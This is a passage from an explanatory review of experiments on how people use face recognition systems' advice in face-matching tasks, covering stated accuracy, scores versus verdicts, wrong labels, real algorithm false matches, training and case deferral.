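In these experiments people judged one set of faces alone and a different set with help, so nobody can tell exactly which answers the advice changed. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, however, 129 Americans judged each pair both before and after seeing the advice. The researchers truthfully told them that the system was 92.3 per cent accurate, and showed each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds.

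Advice improved accuracy most when people had the least time to look, probably because a two-second glance gave them less evidence to weigh against a good system's answer. But the group still did worse on average than the system, and accuracy fell whenever the advice was wrong. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, showed the same pattern, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

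Mueller and colleagues also had people answer twice, but they used a real system's answers without adding any errors. They recruited people living in London and assembled 160 pairs of men's faces that roughly matched the city's ethnic mix. Only 16 of the pairs were mismatches, and the researchers warned participants to expect about 10 per cent. The system judged all 160 pairs correctly, and the researchers told participants that it had been more than 99.9 per cent accurate in earlier tests.

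None of the 110 participants was as accurate as the system. On average they improved with its help, but they often overruled it. The system made no errors for them to accept, so the cause can only be under-reliance. A person who believed the figure of "more than 99.9 per cent" would have expected at most one error in six sets of this size, so even a single disagreement should have made them doubt their own judgement first.

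People may overrule a system because its advice about a pair conflicts with what they see. Mueller and colleagues asked another 111 people to rate how similar the two faces in each pair looked, and later to judge whether they showed the same man. When averaged by pair, the two ratings had correlations above 0.9. The system's scores for match pairs correlated with people's similarity ratings at only about 0.5. An accuracy figure describes the system as a whole, so it may not persuade someone looking at two faces that seem obviously different.

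### Scores against verdicts

Of the 110 people, 54 saw the system's score for each pair and 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5, and explained this to the first group. Seeing the scores didn't make people better at telling match pairs from mismatch pairs. Similarly, Carragher and Hancock found no significant difference when they added a score to the verdict.

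Scores did affect response bias. People who saw only verdicts were more inclined to answer "same" than people who saw scores, so they missed more of the 16 mismatches. This bias was visible in the first 40 pairs and had stabilised by about halfway. It also appeared in the answers they gave before seeing the advice for a pair. Nine in ten verdicts were "match", and people seem to have learned to expect that.

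The 111 people in the similarity study, who had no system, were more biased towards answering "same" than the score group and about as biased as the verdict group. People may therefore develop this bias anyway when nearly all pairs match, and the scores may have reduced it, rather than the verdicts causing it. However, the similarity study used a different procedure, which could also have affected the comparison.

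A tendency to answer "same" can have serious consequences at a border. Mueller and colleagues mention Shamima Begum, who left the UK in 2015 on her older sister's passport. An officer who gets used to seeing "match" and stops expecting anything else is more likely to miss such cases.

Scores also changed how confident people were. Participants answered on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", so the researchers could measure how much each piece of advice changed their confidence. In the score group, advice changed confidence more when the system's score was far from the threshold than when it was close. The correlation between the system's score and the change in confidence was 0.68 for match pairs and 0.63 for mismatch pairs. In the verdict group it was close to zero, because people could not tell which scores were near the threshold.

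Mueller and colleagues call the verdict group over-confident on the close pairs and recommend that operators always see the score. The system was right about those pairs too, so the extra confidence did no harm in this experiment. It would matter with a system that makes mistakes, because mistakes tend to occur near the threshold.

Nobody has shown that people who see scores catch more errors. In Carragher and Hancock's version with scores, the two wrong answers always had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than any correct answer. Someone who used the scores well could have given those two pairs extra attention. But two pairs in 84 are too few to affect overall accuracy much, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone did. Mueller and colleagues ran the score and verdict versions as consecutive studies instead of assigning people to them at random. Their recommendation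 is sensible, but it is based on differences in bias and confidence among 110 lay volunteers.

### Why the studies differ about trust

Trust correlated with improvement among the 160 Americans but not among the Londoners. Mueller and colleagues asked the verdict group ten questions about trust in AI, and the answers had a correlation of −0.04 with "adherence", which they calculated with essentially the same formula as the improvement measure above.

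The Americans rated their trust in the particular system they were about to use, while the Londoners answered questions adapted from research on police use of AI. A person might object to police using AI and still accept that a program is good at comparing two photographs. The table gives the correlations with improvement. A dash means the paper reports no such figure.

| Belief or attitude | 160 Americans | 56 Londoners |
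|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system minus self-confidence | 0.32 | – |
| Trust in the system | 0.18 | – |
| Trust in AI generally | – | −0.04 |
| Estimate of the system's accuracy | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Estimate of own accuracy | −0.11 | 0.17 |

Both studies asked people directly about the system's accuracy, and the results were nearly the same. The London figure of 0.22 isn't statistically significant by itself, but that could easily be due to the smaller sample. With 56 people, even the −0.04 for general trust is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.3 to 0.2. The studies therefore may not disagree, except that a general attitude to AI seems to be a poor guide to how people use a particular system.

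Other differences could also matter. The Americans rated their trust before using the system and the Londoners afterwards. The American test had equal numbers of match and mismatch pairs, and its system sometimes made mistakes, so trusting it could hurt as well as help. The Londoners had to answer each pair before they saw the advice, and people who have just said "definitely different" may be reluctant to change their minds, however much they trust computers.

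Differences in design may also explain why the studies disagree about skill. Londoners who did well alone tended to achieve more of the improvement available to them (a correlation of 0.37), while Americans who did well alone tended to achieve less (−0.24). The Americans judged different faces in each half, so someone who was lucky in the first half would tend to do worse in the second and seem unable to use advice. The Londoners judged the same faces both times, which removes much of that luck.

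### Hearing a figure, believing it and acting on it

An operator has to take in a stated accuracy, believe it and act on it before it can affect a decision. The experiments suggest that taking in the figure is easy, since few people failed the memory check. Most people also largely believed it, as the median estimate of 95 per cent shows, though a minority put the system's accuracy much lower. The largest failure was in acting on it. Most of the 160 Americans thought the system was better than they were, yet only eight accepted all its answers.

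Some of that failure may be reasonable. A person who is nearly certain about a pair should overrule a system that is wrong one time in 20, and 37 of the 160 did better than the system by overruling it at the right times. But people's certainty was often misplaced, and they can't learn from the system's average accuracy which of their strong impressions are wrong.

The correlations between belief and improvement don't show that believing in the system makes people follow it. In the earlier analysis of 101 people, and in Mueller and colleagues' study, people answered the questions after the task. Someone who had followed the advice and found the task easier might have rated the system highly as a result. Experience can change opinions. Of the 30 Americans who distrusted the system beforehand, 14 said afterwards that they trusted it had helped.

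The researchers asked the 160 Americans beforehand, which rules out that explanation but leaves others. Someone who pays attention to instructions may be more likely both to repeat the stated 95 per cent and to use the advice sensibly. Someone who generally defers to others may rate the system highly and follow its advice, without the rating influencing the decision. The correlations would look the same in either case.

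To test whether belief causes reliance, researchers have to change what people believe and see whether their behaviour changes. Carragher and Hancock told one group the system's exact accuracy and withheld it from another, but they didn't report whether the figure changed anyone's beliefs. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) told people that an algorithm was either 65 or 95 per cent accurate. They concluded that awareness of possible errors reduced the extra influence the algorithm's answers had when masks hid part of the face. Because the answers were random, the experiment can show that a stated figure changes how far people follow advice, but not that a true figure helps them follow the right advice.

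## Experiments in which the system's advice is wrong

A human check improves on a face recognition system only if the person catches some of its errors. In the experiments on stated accuracy, the good systems made so few errors that the results provide little evidence of how often people catch them. Other researchers have given participants wrong advice often, or have collected pairs of faces that real systems got wrong.

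### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Fysh and Bindemann ran three experiments, each with 30 students at the University of Kent. The students compared 210 pairs of photographs, 15 of which were mismatches. Each pair had a coloured label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved", imitating the screen that supervisors of passport gates use. The labels were correct on 60 per cent of pairs, wrong on 20 per cent and unresolved on the rest.

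In the first experiment, the researchers told students to ignore the labels. In the second, they told students to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Instruction | Pair | Correct label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Match | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Mismatch | 69% | 63% | 61% |
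| Check each pair | Match | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Mismatch | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The labels had some influence even on students who were trying to ignore them. Students who were checking the labels were about 20 points less accurate when the label was wrong than when it was correct.

Many of the errors would have happened without the wrong advice. In the second experiment, students accepted 52 per cent of the mismatches labelled "same" and 31 per cent of the unresolved ones. The wrong label therefore accounts for about 21 of the 52 points, and the rest reflects how hard it is to compare strangers' faces.

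In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann tried to build trust in the labels by giving feedback after each of the first 70 answers and including no wrong labels until the last 70 pairs. In those last pairs, students were 25 points less accurate with wrong labels than with correct ones on match pairs, and 39 points less accurate on mismatch pairs. They did significantly worse on wrongly labelled pairs than the students who had tried to ignore the labels, and no better on correctly labelled ones.

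An operator whose system has been right for months is in a similar position, so the 39-point drop is worrying. But each student saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch in the last block, so the accuracy figure for those pairs comes from 30 answers, and the true drop could be much smaller or larger.

Students also overruled correct labels, doing so on 15 per cent of match pairs and 30 per cent of mismatch pairs in the second experiment. This was more reasonable than overruling a system that is right 97.6 per cent of the time, because a quarter of the labels with a verdict were wrong.

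### What a wrong label changes

One explanation for these results was that the labels drew attention away from the faces. If so, people who see labels should be worse at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. Howard and colleagues tested this with 376 volunteers in Maryland, and analysed the answers of the 343 who passed a check with celebrities' faces.

Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs. One group saw no labels, another saw labels said to come from a computer, and a third saw labels said to come from a person. Each pair was labeled "same" for half the people who saw labels and "different" for the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

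Before starting, each group was asked whether it trusted either itself, a computer or another human to identify a person. Of those asked about themselves, 73 per cent said yes, compared with 56 per cent of those asked about a computer and 53 per cent of those asked about another human. Outright distrust was more common towards other humans (18 per cent) than towards computers (8 per cent).

The labels had no detectable effect on sensitivity, which was 1.39 without labels, 1.38 for pairs labelled "different" and 1.24 for pairs labelled "same", but they did change response bias. People called 72 per cent of match pairs "same" when the pairs were labelled "same", and 66 per cent when they were labelled "different". For mismatch pairs, the figures were 25 and 17 per cent. People evidently still looked at the faces, but needed less evidence to choose the answer on the label.

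Overall accuracy stayed between 73 and 75 per cent because the help from correct labels roughly cancelled the harm from wrong ones. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the labels had no effect.

The supposed source of the labels hardly mattered either. On mismatch pairs, the difference between the two labels was 8.7 points when they came from a "computer" and 8.3 when they came from a "human", even though people distrusted other humans more than computers. This compares whole groups, so individuals who trust computers more may still follow them more.

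Barragan and colleagues repeated the experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic, and for some volunteers they added a digital mask to one face in each pair. The table shows how often people in both studies wrongly called mismatch pairs "same". The last column gives the difference in response bias between the two labels.

| Study and condition | Label "different" | No label | Label "same" | Difference in bias |
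|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues, no masks | 17% | 19% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | 16% | 14% | 21% | 0.21 |
| Barragan and colleagues, masks | 13% | – | 33% | 0.45 |
| Masks, "65% accurate" | 24% | – | 29% | 0.16 |
| Masks, "95% accurate" | 21% | – | 32% | 0.25 |

Masks more than doubled the influence of the labels. That is partly sensible, because someone who sees less of a face has more reason to take advice, though these labels were random and couldn't help. People also didn't notice how much worse they had become, which is more troubling. Their accuracy fell from about 80 per cent without masks to between 63 and 70 per cent with them, but their average certainty was the same.

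The last two rows come from the study in which Barragan and colleagues told other volunteers how accurate the algorithm was. The labels had significantly less influence on people who were told "65 per cent" than on people who saw masks and were told no figure. The paper reports no such significant difference for "95 per cent", which is closer to the figure that an agency with a good system would have to give its staff.

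Trust fell during the task. Beforehand, 69 per cent of people in these two groups said they would trust an algorithm to identify a person. Afterwards, 53 per cent of those who heard "95 per cent" and 45 per cent of those who heard "65 per cent" still said so. Nobody told them which answers were right, so they presumably compared the labels with their own impressions. An operator who judges a good system this way will trust it less whenever it correctly labels two similar-looking people as different people.

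### Why invented errors are a limited test

In these experiments, the researchers assigned wrong labels regardless of how alike the faces looked. Real systems fail on particular pairs, and Mueller and colleagues point out that people tend to fail on the same ones. The volunteers in Barragan and colleagues' study caught most of the false "same" labels, but a modern commercial algorithm would have judged every pair in that study correctly.

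Missed matches may be easier for people to correct than false ones. A system often misses a match because of a bad photograph, an injury, heavy make-up or a mask, all of which a person can see and allow for. A false match between two lookalikes may offer no such clue.

The invented labels were also wrong far too often to be realistic. Mueller and colleagues note that unrealistically low accuracy can discourage people from relying on a system. Operators who almost never see an error may defer to the advice more than these volunteers did. Real false matches are probably also harder to spot than the invented ones.

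### Lookalikes from a passport database

White and colleagues' passport-search experiments used lists of eight faces that commercial software had picked from more than a million Australian passport photographs. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Every list therefore had at least seven wrong faces. They shuffled the faces, so participants couldn't use the order as a clue.

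In the first experiment, 36 students took as long as they liked over each list. They gave the right answer for 45.1 per cent of adults, 41.1 per cent of adolescents and 39.0 per cent of children. The children's photographs were only about six years apart, compared with almost ten for the adults', but a child's face changes more in that time.

Ageing can't explain all the errors, because people also did badly on lists that didn't contain the applicant, where they only had to reject eight strangers. White and colleagues blame the size of the database, and another result fits this explanation. People were slightly more accurate with non-white applicants (52.3 per cent) than with white ones (48.1 per cent), the opposite of what earlier studies had found. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more faces from which to pick lookalikes for white applicants.

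In the second experiment, 48 students and members of the public, 24 passport staff and seven specialist examiners had 18 seconds per list. The examiners' advantage of about 20 points came mainly from rejecting lookalikes. When the applicant was absent, their error rate was about 25 points lower than the students'. When the applicant was present, they picked the wrong person much less often, but were just as likely as everyone else to say that the applicant wasn't there. Checking for false matches requires rejecting lookalikes, but seven people are too few to show how much better examiners are in general.

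The passport staff reviewed about 60 of these lists a day at work. Individual officers' accuracy ranged from 20 to 85 per cent, and length of service again didn't predict it.

These errors came from the faces themselves, but a display can add to them, as Stewart and Kukucka found with their random confidence scores.

### Real false matches from four commercial systems

In 2020, Howard and colleagues called for tests using face pairs that algorithms actually get wrong. Some of them have now run such a test. For *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers false matches from four commercial algorithms.

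They began with good passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people, and ran every possible comparison between different people through each algorithm. For each algorithm they found the thresholds that would let through one false match in 1,000 comparisons, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These thresholds divide the false matches into three ranges:

- lower: pairs that pass a threshold of one in 1,000 but not one of one in 10,000
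- medium: pairs that pass one in 10,000 but not one in 100,000
- higher: pairs that pass one in 100,000 but not one in a million.

This method lets us compare the algorithms even though their scores use different scales. All four missed at most about 1 per cent of match pairs at any of these settings, so a buyer comparing only their accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one to another.

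The researchers removed twins, then took three of the highest-scoring pairs from each range for each algorithm. Each volunteer saw one algorithm's nine false matches, mixed with three pairs that did show the same person, and rated each pair from "absolutely certain these are different people" to "absolutely certain this is the same person". The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

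Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of false matches in the lower range and 21 per cent in the higher range. The table shows the share they caught instead. Its figures for the medium range and for the separate algorithms are calculated from the sensitivity and response bias that Edakoth and colleagues report.

| Algorithm | Lower range | Medium range | Higher range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 90% | 84% |
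| B | 93% | 89% | 76% |
| C | 89% | 89% | 71% |
| D | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| All four | 92% | 90% | 79% |

People caught most of the errors in every range, but fewer in the higher one, where sensitivity was 1.24, compared with 1.81 in the lower range. The algorithms' closest lookalikes were harder to tell apart than the pairs in the updated Glasgow test, which humans helped to choose for their difficulty and which gives sensitivities of 1.64 to 1.75. The paper's figures show that wrong acceptances more than doubled while detection fell by about 13 points, although the text says at one point that detection "dropped by more than half".

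A stricter threshold removes the easier false matches, so reviewers see only the hard ones, but fewer errors get past both the system and the reviewer. Suppose a system makes ten million comparisons between different people. At a threshold of one in 10,000, it produces 1,000 false matches, about 900 from the medium range and 100 harder ones. If reviewers accept 10 per cent of the 900 and 21 per cent of the 100, about 110 errors get through. At one in 100,000, only the 100 hard ones reach a reviewer, and about 21 get through. Reviewers catch a smaller share of the false matches at the stricter threshold, but the system and reviewers together make about a fifth as many errors.

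The differences between algorithms are less certain. In the higher range, people accepted 29 per cent of algorithm C's false matches and about 17 per cent of A's and D's. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that some algorithms suit human review better than others, and recommend that buyers take this into account. The differences are statistically significant, and about 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, but each percentage depends on just three pairs of faces. One unusually similar pair could make an algorithm look bad, and testing more volunteers on the same pairs wouldn't correct for that. The results are a good reason to test reviewers on a product's errors before buying it, but they don't yet justify avoiding algorithm C.

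The volunteers never saw an algorithm's verdict, so the study measures how well people can detect false matches but not how often they would defer to a system that displayed "match". Three-quarters of the pairs were mismatches, which probably made the volunteers more willing to answer "different". Both features suggest that operators would catch fewer errors than the volunteers did. However, the researchers chose the hardest pairs in each range, and trained examiners would probably do better. Worse photographs, larger databases and stricter thresholds could make the task harder.

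The volunteers recognised only 67 per cent of the match pairs. These were harder than usual because they were the lowest-scoring match pairs above all the thresholds, and counting "not sure" as "different" lowered the figure further. Even so, people who catch four in five false matches may be of little use at a passport gate if they also turn away a third of honest travellers.

### Why more trust can't cure both kinds of error

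The same person can reject good advice and accept bad advice without having any particular attitude to the system. Suppose Edakoth and colleagues had shown the word "match" beside every pair, and the volunteers had ignored it. The volunteers would have overruled 33 per cent of the correct match reports and agreed with 21 per cent of the false ones in the higher range. Both kinds of error would have come from difficulty telling strangers apart.

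Suppose they trust the system enough to need less evidence before they answer "same". In signal detection terms, their response bias moves towards "same" while their sensitivity stays at 1.24. The table shows the calculated results.

| Move towards "same" | Correct match reports overruled | False match reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 7% | 58% |

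Each increase in trust trades one kind of error for the other.

How much people should trust the system depends on how many of its reports are false and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 10 of every 10,000 match reports are false, a move of 0.5 would prevent almost 1,600 wrongful rejections and add about two false matches. By a simple count of errors, people should trust the system much more. But a border agency that employs the reviewer to catch those 10 impostors might consider a false match much worse than a wrongful rejection.

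To reduce both kinds of error, people must either become better at telling the faces apart, as the specialist examiners seem to be, or trust the advice more when it is right than when it is wrong, which Lee and See called resolution. The evidence on whether ordinary volunteers can do this is discouraging. In the last experiment by Carragher and Hancock, volunteers struggled even when the system's errors were on easy pairs.

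### When impostors are rare

Most experiments use equal numbers of match and mismatch pairs, but few travellers carry somebody else's passport. *You shall not pass* (2020), a study of fake IDs, suggests that fewer than 1 per cent of passengers do. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent.

People often miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25 per cent of mismatches when these made up half the pairs, but nearly 50 per cent when they made up a tenth. *You shall not pass* found that people also made more errors on matches when only 20 per cent of pairs were matches.

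The evidence is mixed. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two studies that found no significant difference in performance when mismatches were rare, but also several in which people adjusted their response bias to suit the more common kind of pair.

That adjustment is rational for someone who wants to give as many correct answers as possible. Take an operator who is right 80 per cent of the time on both kinds of pair, which means a sensitivity of about 1.7. If 10 per cent of pairs are mismatches, the response bias that produces the most correct answers is

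*c* = ln(0.1 / 0.9) / 1.7 ≈ −1.3,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With that strong leaning towards "same", the operator is right about 92 per cent of the time overall but misses 67 per cent of the mismatches. If only 1 per cent of pairs are mismatches, the same reasoning leads to missing about 97 per cent of them. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiments, a student who answered "same" every time would have been right on 93 per cent of pairs and caught nobody. Missing rare impostors therefore needn't be a sign of laziness or inattention. An agency that wants its staff to catch them has to make clear that a missed impostor matters much more than a needless question to an honest traveller.

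Experience doesn't seem to protect people from this. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) tested security professionals on fake IDs and found them no better than other people. It attributes this to their limited awareness of how often they are wrong, and possibly to their reliance on digital aids, especially when fakes are rare. It also suggests that they may concentrate on whether the document is genuine and neglect the face.

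A face recognition system stops most impostors, so the false matches left for an operator to find are even rarer than impostors. Suppose a million people use passport gates that only just meet the Frontex limits, and one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor. The gates would stop 999 of the 1,000 impostors and let one through, or a few more if impostors borrow passports from people who look like them. An operator who checked every reported match would see nearly a million correct matches for each false one.

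The same gates would also refuse about 50,000 honest travellers, so 98 per cent of refusals would be wrong. Howard and colleagues expected that operators might make a habit of explaining refusals away and overruling them. Overruling a refusal at these gates would nearly always be right, but overruling every refusal would also let in the 999 impostors the system had caught.

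## Experiments on training, explanations and displays

People can't tell from a system's average accuracy whether its answer about a particular pair of faces is wrong. Researchers have tried to help by warning people about errors, letting them practise, and showing them the system's confidence in its answer. Others have changed when people see the advice or which cases they are given.

Practice in comparing faces may improve a person's own judgement, while teaching them about the system may help them decide how much weight to give its advice. These are different skills, and someone could be excellent at comparing faces but poor at weighing the system's advice.

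### Skill with faces and skill with advice

In a Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, Ng (2024) compared 28 face-matching professionals, 17 of them forensic facial examiners, with 28 novices of similar age and the same mix of men and women. Everyone judged 40 pairs of faces, saw the system's label for each, rated their trust in that label from 0 to 100, and answered again. Half the labels were wrong, but Ng told participants only that the system's reliability was unknown.

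| | Accuracy, correct label | Accuracy, wrong label | Trust, correct label | Trust, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 95.4% | 71.8% | 55 | 35 |
| Novices | 87.5% | 68.2% | 72 | 52 |

The professionals trusted the labels less and changed their answers less often. They were clearly more accurate than the novices when the label was correct, but not significantly more accurate when it was wrong. Expertise with faces therefore may not protect people from bad advice. But with 28 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. It also compared existing groups instead of testing people before and after a course, so it can't show what training in face comparison would do.

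Both groups trusted the wrong labels about 20 points less than the correct ones. They had already answered when the label appeared, and people naturally give a low rating to a label that contradicts their answer, so the difference need not mean they had learned anything about the system.

### General warnings

In an earlier experiment, Ng gave 100 volunteers a difficult 40-pair test. Some had no help, some saw labels that were always right, and others saw labels that were right 70 per cent of the time. Ng warned everyone who saw labels that the labels might be inaccurate.

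| Help | People | Match pairs correct | Mismatch pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 66.7% | 64.4% |
| Labels always right | 33 | 70.8% | 58.9% |
| Labels right 70% of the time | 35 | 74.3% | 56.0% |

All three groups averaged about 65 per cent, although anyone who copied the perfect labels would have scored 100. The less reliable labels made people more inclined to answer "same" but had no detectable effect on sensitivity. In Ng's pilot study with the same test, perfect labels had raised the score from 0.71 to 0.83, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Only 11 people in the pilot saw those labels, so the two results may differ partly by chance.

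Trust ratings averaged about 55 for the perfect labels and 61 for the less reliable ones, a difference that wasn't significant. People may have failed to notice the wrong labels because many of them probably matched what people thought they saw. Ng put the wrong labels on the match pairs that the algorithm had scored as least alike and the mismatch pairs it had scored as most alike.

A specific warning about accuracy did little better in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. In its first experiment, 94 students judged 192 pairs. One block had no advice. In the others, students had help from a system that was right 92.7 per cent of the time, and the screen gave its accuracy as 95 per cent, 70 per cent or unknown, depending on the block.

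The students did significantly better with advice than without it when the screen showed "95%" or "unknown". The improvement narrowly missed significance when it showed "70%". Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of block with advice. There was a hint that people who saw the lower figure rejected more advice, good and bad, but the system was wrong on only 14 pairs, too few to establish this.

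### Practice with the system's answers

People could learn what a system is like through practice, without anybody describing it to them. But practice can also mislead them, as when students in Fysh and Bindemann's study came to rely too much on labels that had not yet been wrong.

*Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios* (Estévez Almenzar, 2025) tested how well people can recognise a bad system for themselves. Volunteers judged 30 pairs of faces. After each answer, they saw a simulated system's answer and score, and could change their own answer. The system was right 95, 50 or 5 per cent of the time. With easy pairs, people rated the better systems as more useful. With hard pairs, their ratings of the three systems didn't differ significantly, even though the worst one cut their accuracy from 54 to 38 per cent. Each group had only 20 people, but the result suggests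 that people learn less about how good a system is from hard pairs, where they most need its help.

Estévez Almenzar then added a short practice phase for another 240 people. They judged ten pairs without advice, then saw a table of their answers beside the system's. Some also saw the right answers. The thesis reports that this practice could improve people's results with the accurate system and stop the bad systems from making them worse. It also reports better-calibrated trust, though the effects depended on how hard the pairs were and whether people saw the right answers.

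This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The 240 people were split among 12 combinations of system, difficulty and feedback, with about 20 people in each. None were left to form a new group without practice, so the comparison was apparently with people from the earlier experiment.

Ten pairs are enough to reveal a terrible system, but not to show where a good one fails. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of getting ten random pairs all right. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the chance is 99 per cent. A course on a good system's errors would therefore need a collection of real failures. The trainer would have to explain how rare they are, or people might leave thinking the system often fails.

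### Showing how sure the system is

Seeing the system's score could help people decide which answers to doubt, because real errors tend to have scores near the threshold. Ng tested this with 36 volunteers, who judged 100 match pairs and 8 mismatch pairs. About half the match pairs had the wrong label, "different". Ng told the volunteers that the system compared a dissimilarity score with a threshold, and showed them the score in one of the two blocks of trials.

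The scores made no detectable difference to accuracy. When the label was correct, people were right on 84.8 per cent of match pairs with scores and 85.1 per cent without. When the label was wrong, the figures were 55.2 and 57.0 per cent. Trust didn't change significantly either. Ng analysed only match pairs, so the experiment can't show whether scores help people catch an impostor. The wrong labels were also invented, and the scores beside them didn't come from a real system's mistakes.

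A pilot study with 32 students tested scores without labels, using a much weaker algorithm. Accuracy was lower with the scores, but not significantly. Ng reports a significant fall in sensitivity, though the analysis seems to count each student twice. Counting each once would probably make this fall non-significant too.

The third experiment in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* used a real system's mistakes. The system was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In half of 160 trials, 75 people saw a similarity percentage beside the system's verdict, and in the other half only the verdict. The percentages raised people's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, and all of the gain came from pairs the system got right. On pairs it got wrong, accuracy was slightly but not significantly lower with the percentages.

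People also became more certain of their answers when they saw the percentages. Yet the system's mistakes had scores close to its cut-off, which could have served as a warning. The paper suggests that people find a verdict more convincing when there is a number beside it, but are encouraged to think for themselves when they see only a number, as in the study by Mueller and colleagues. It didn't compare the two displays directly.

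One way to stop a similarity percentage from making every verdict more convincing is to show it only when people ask. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tried this with 77 volunteers and a system that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. People asked for the percentage for 12 per cent of the pairs the system got right and 20 per cent of those it got wrong, so they had some sense of when its advice was doubtful. But they did no better overall than when the percentage was always visible.

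When the advice was correct, people were less accurate on the pairs for which they requested the percentage. This doesn't show that the percentages were "actually detrimental", as Kokje and colleagues claim, because people chose when to ask and probably did so on pairs where they already doubted the advice. They might have rejected it just as often without the percentage.

Another kind of explanation highlights the parts of a face that most influenced the score. It could reveal that a system had relied on a shadow or the edge of a pair of glasses. But according to Kokje and colleagues, some studies of explanations in other fields found better decisions, some found no effect, and others found that people accepted more bad advice. Having an explanation at all may have made those people trust the system more. A useful test of highlighting would therefore have to include wrong answers from a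 real system and check whether people rejected more of them without also rejecting more correct ones.

### Advice after the person has decided

People who see advice immediately may look at the faces less carefully. Kokje and colleagues therefore let another 80 volunteers decide when to see the system's advice. They asked for it on 26.5 per cent of pairs and usually followed it. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when the advice was always visible, because not asking also meant missing correct advice.

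In the last experiment, 86 people judged some pairs alone, some with the system's verdict visible from the start, and some by answering first and then seeing the verdict only if it disagreed with them. They knew that the system could be wrong, but not how often. Both kinds of advice improved accuracy, and the difference between them wasn't significant. The table gives each result as a share of all decisions. The accuracy with immediate advice is calculated from the two error rates below it.

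| | Advice from the start | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Rejected a correct system answer | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Ended up agreeing with a wrong system answer | 2.1% | 2.8% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. That describes how people treated the advice they saw, but the totals show the opposite, because people rejected fewer correct answers overall and ended up agreeing with more wrong ones. The increase in wrong answers came from pairs on which the person and the system made the same mistake, since no advice appeared to prompt a second look.

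In the published figures, people changed their answer after about 59 per cent of the system's correct objections and 16 per cent of its wrong ones. They could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, though they still rejected two in five valid corrections. With this method the group was slightly more accurate than the system alone, which scored 92.5 per cent. Groups of volunteers rarely manage this, but the margin is too small to show that the method would reliably beat a system.

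### Choosing which cases reach a person

An agency could also let the system decide the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Staff would then need to know less about the system, because they would no longer have to work out which of its answers to doubt.

Salehi, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Deferral in a Human-AI Joint Face-Matching Task*, varied how often an automated system deferred to a person. When the system deferred more often, sensitivity was higher, but the workload was heavier, fewer cases were processed and participants trusted the AI less. This lower trust isn't necessarily well calibrated, because a system that refers its doubtful cases to a person may be more reliable on the cases it decides itself.

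Estévez Almenzar used two neural networks and human judgements of 543 pairs to explore the order in which people should review cases. The machine's answers were 93.5 per cent accurate before human review. Review improved the combined result faster when people began with the least certain pairs and gave priority to those on which the two networks disagreed. A second algorithm can therefore help to find doubtful cases even if reviewers never see its answers.

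Deferral improves accuracy only if people do better than the system on the cases they receive. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 pairs, and 80 of them are among the 500 pairs closest to its threshold. It is right on 84 per cent of those 500. A person who decided them alone and was right 80 per cent of the time would make 100 errors, 20 more than the system. The person might well do worse than that, because pairs near the threshold may also be hard for people.

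Sorting the cases can also change the proportion of mismatches that people see. The second experiment in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* gave 78 people blocks in which 50, 10 or 5 per cent of pairs were mismatches, without telling them the proportions. The proportion did not significantly affect accuracy or how people used the advice, but people leaned towards answering "same" when mismatches were rare. The 10 and 5 per cent blocks had only four and two mismatches respectively, so the results are weak evidence that people catch rare impostors as well as common ones.

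### Teaching where the system fails

The best argument for teaching operators the pattern of a system's errors comes from Lee and See's idea of resolution. To trust a system more when it is right than when it is wrong, a person needs some way to tell the difference. Blur, an unusual angle and a score near the threshold are all signs that the system may be wrong. The volunteers who questioned wrong advice more often than correct advice already had some ability to tell the two apart, which training could build on.

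But knowing that a system is weaker on a certain kind of photograph doesn't always justify overruling it. Suppose a system is right 99 per cent of the time overall but only 95 per cent of the time with old photographs, and an operator is right 80 per cent of the time. If half the pairs are matches and their errors are independent, the system is right in about 83 per cent of their disagreements over old photographs, so the operator should still follow it. If the system were right on only 70 per cent of side views, it would be right in about 37 per cent of disagreements over them, and the operator should usually overrule it.

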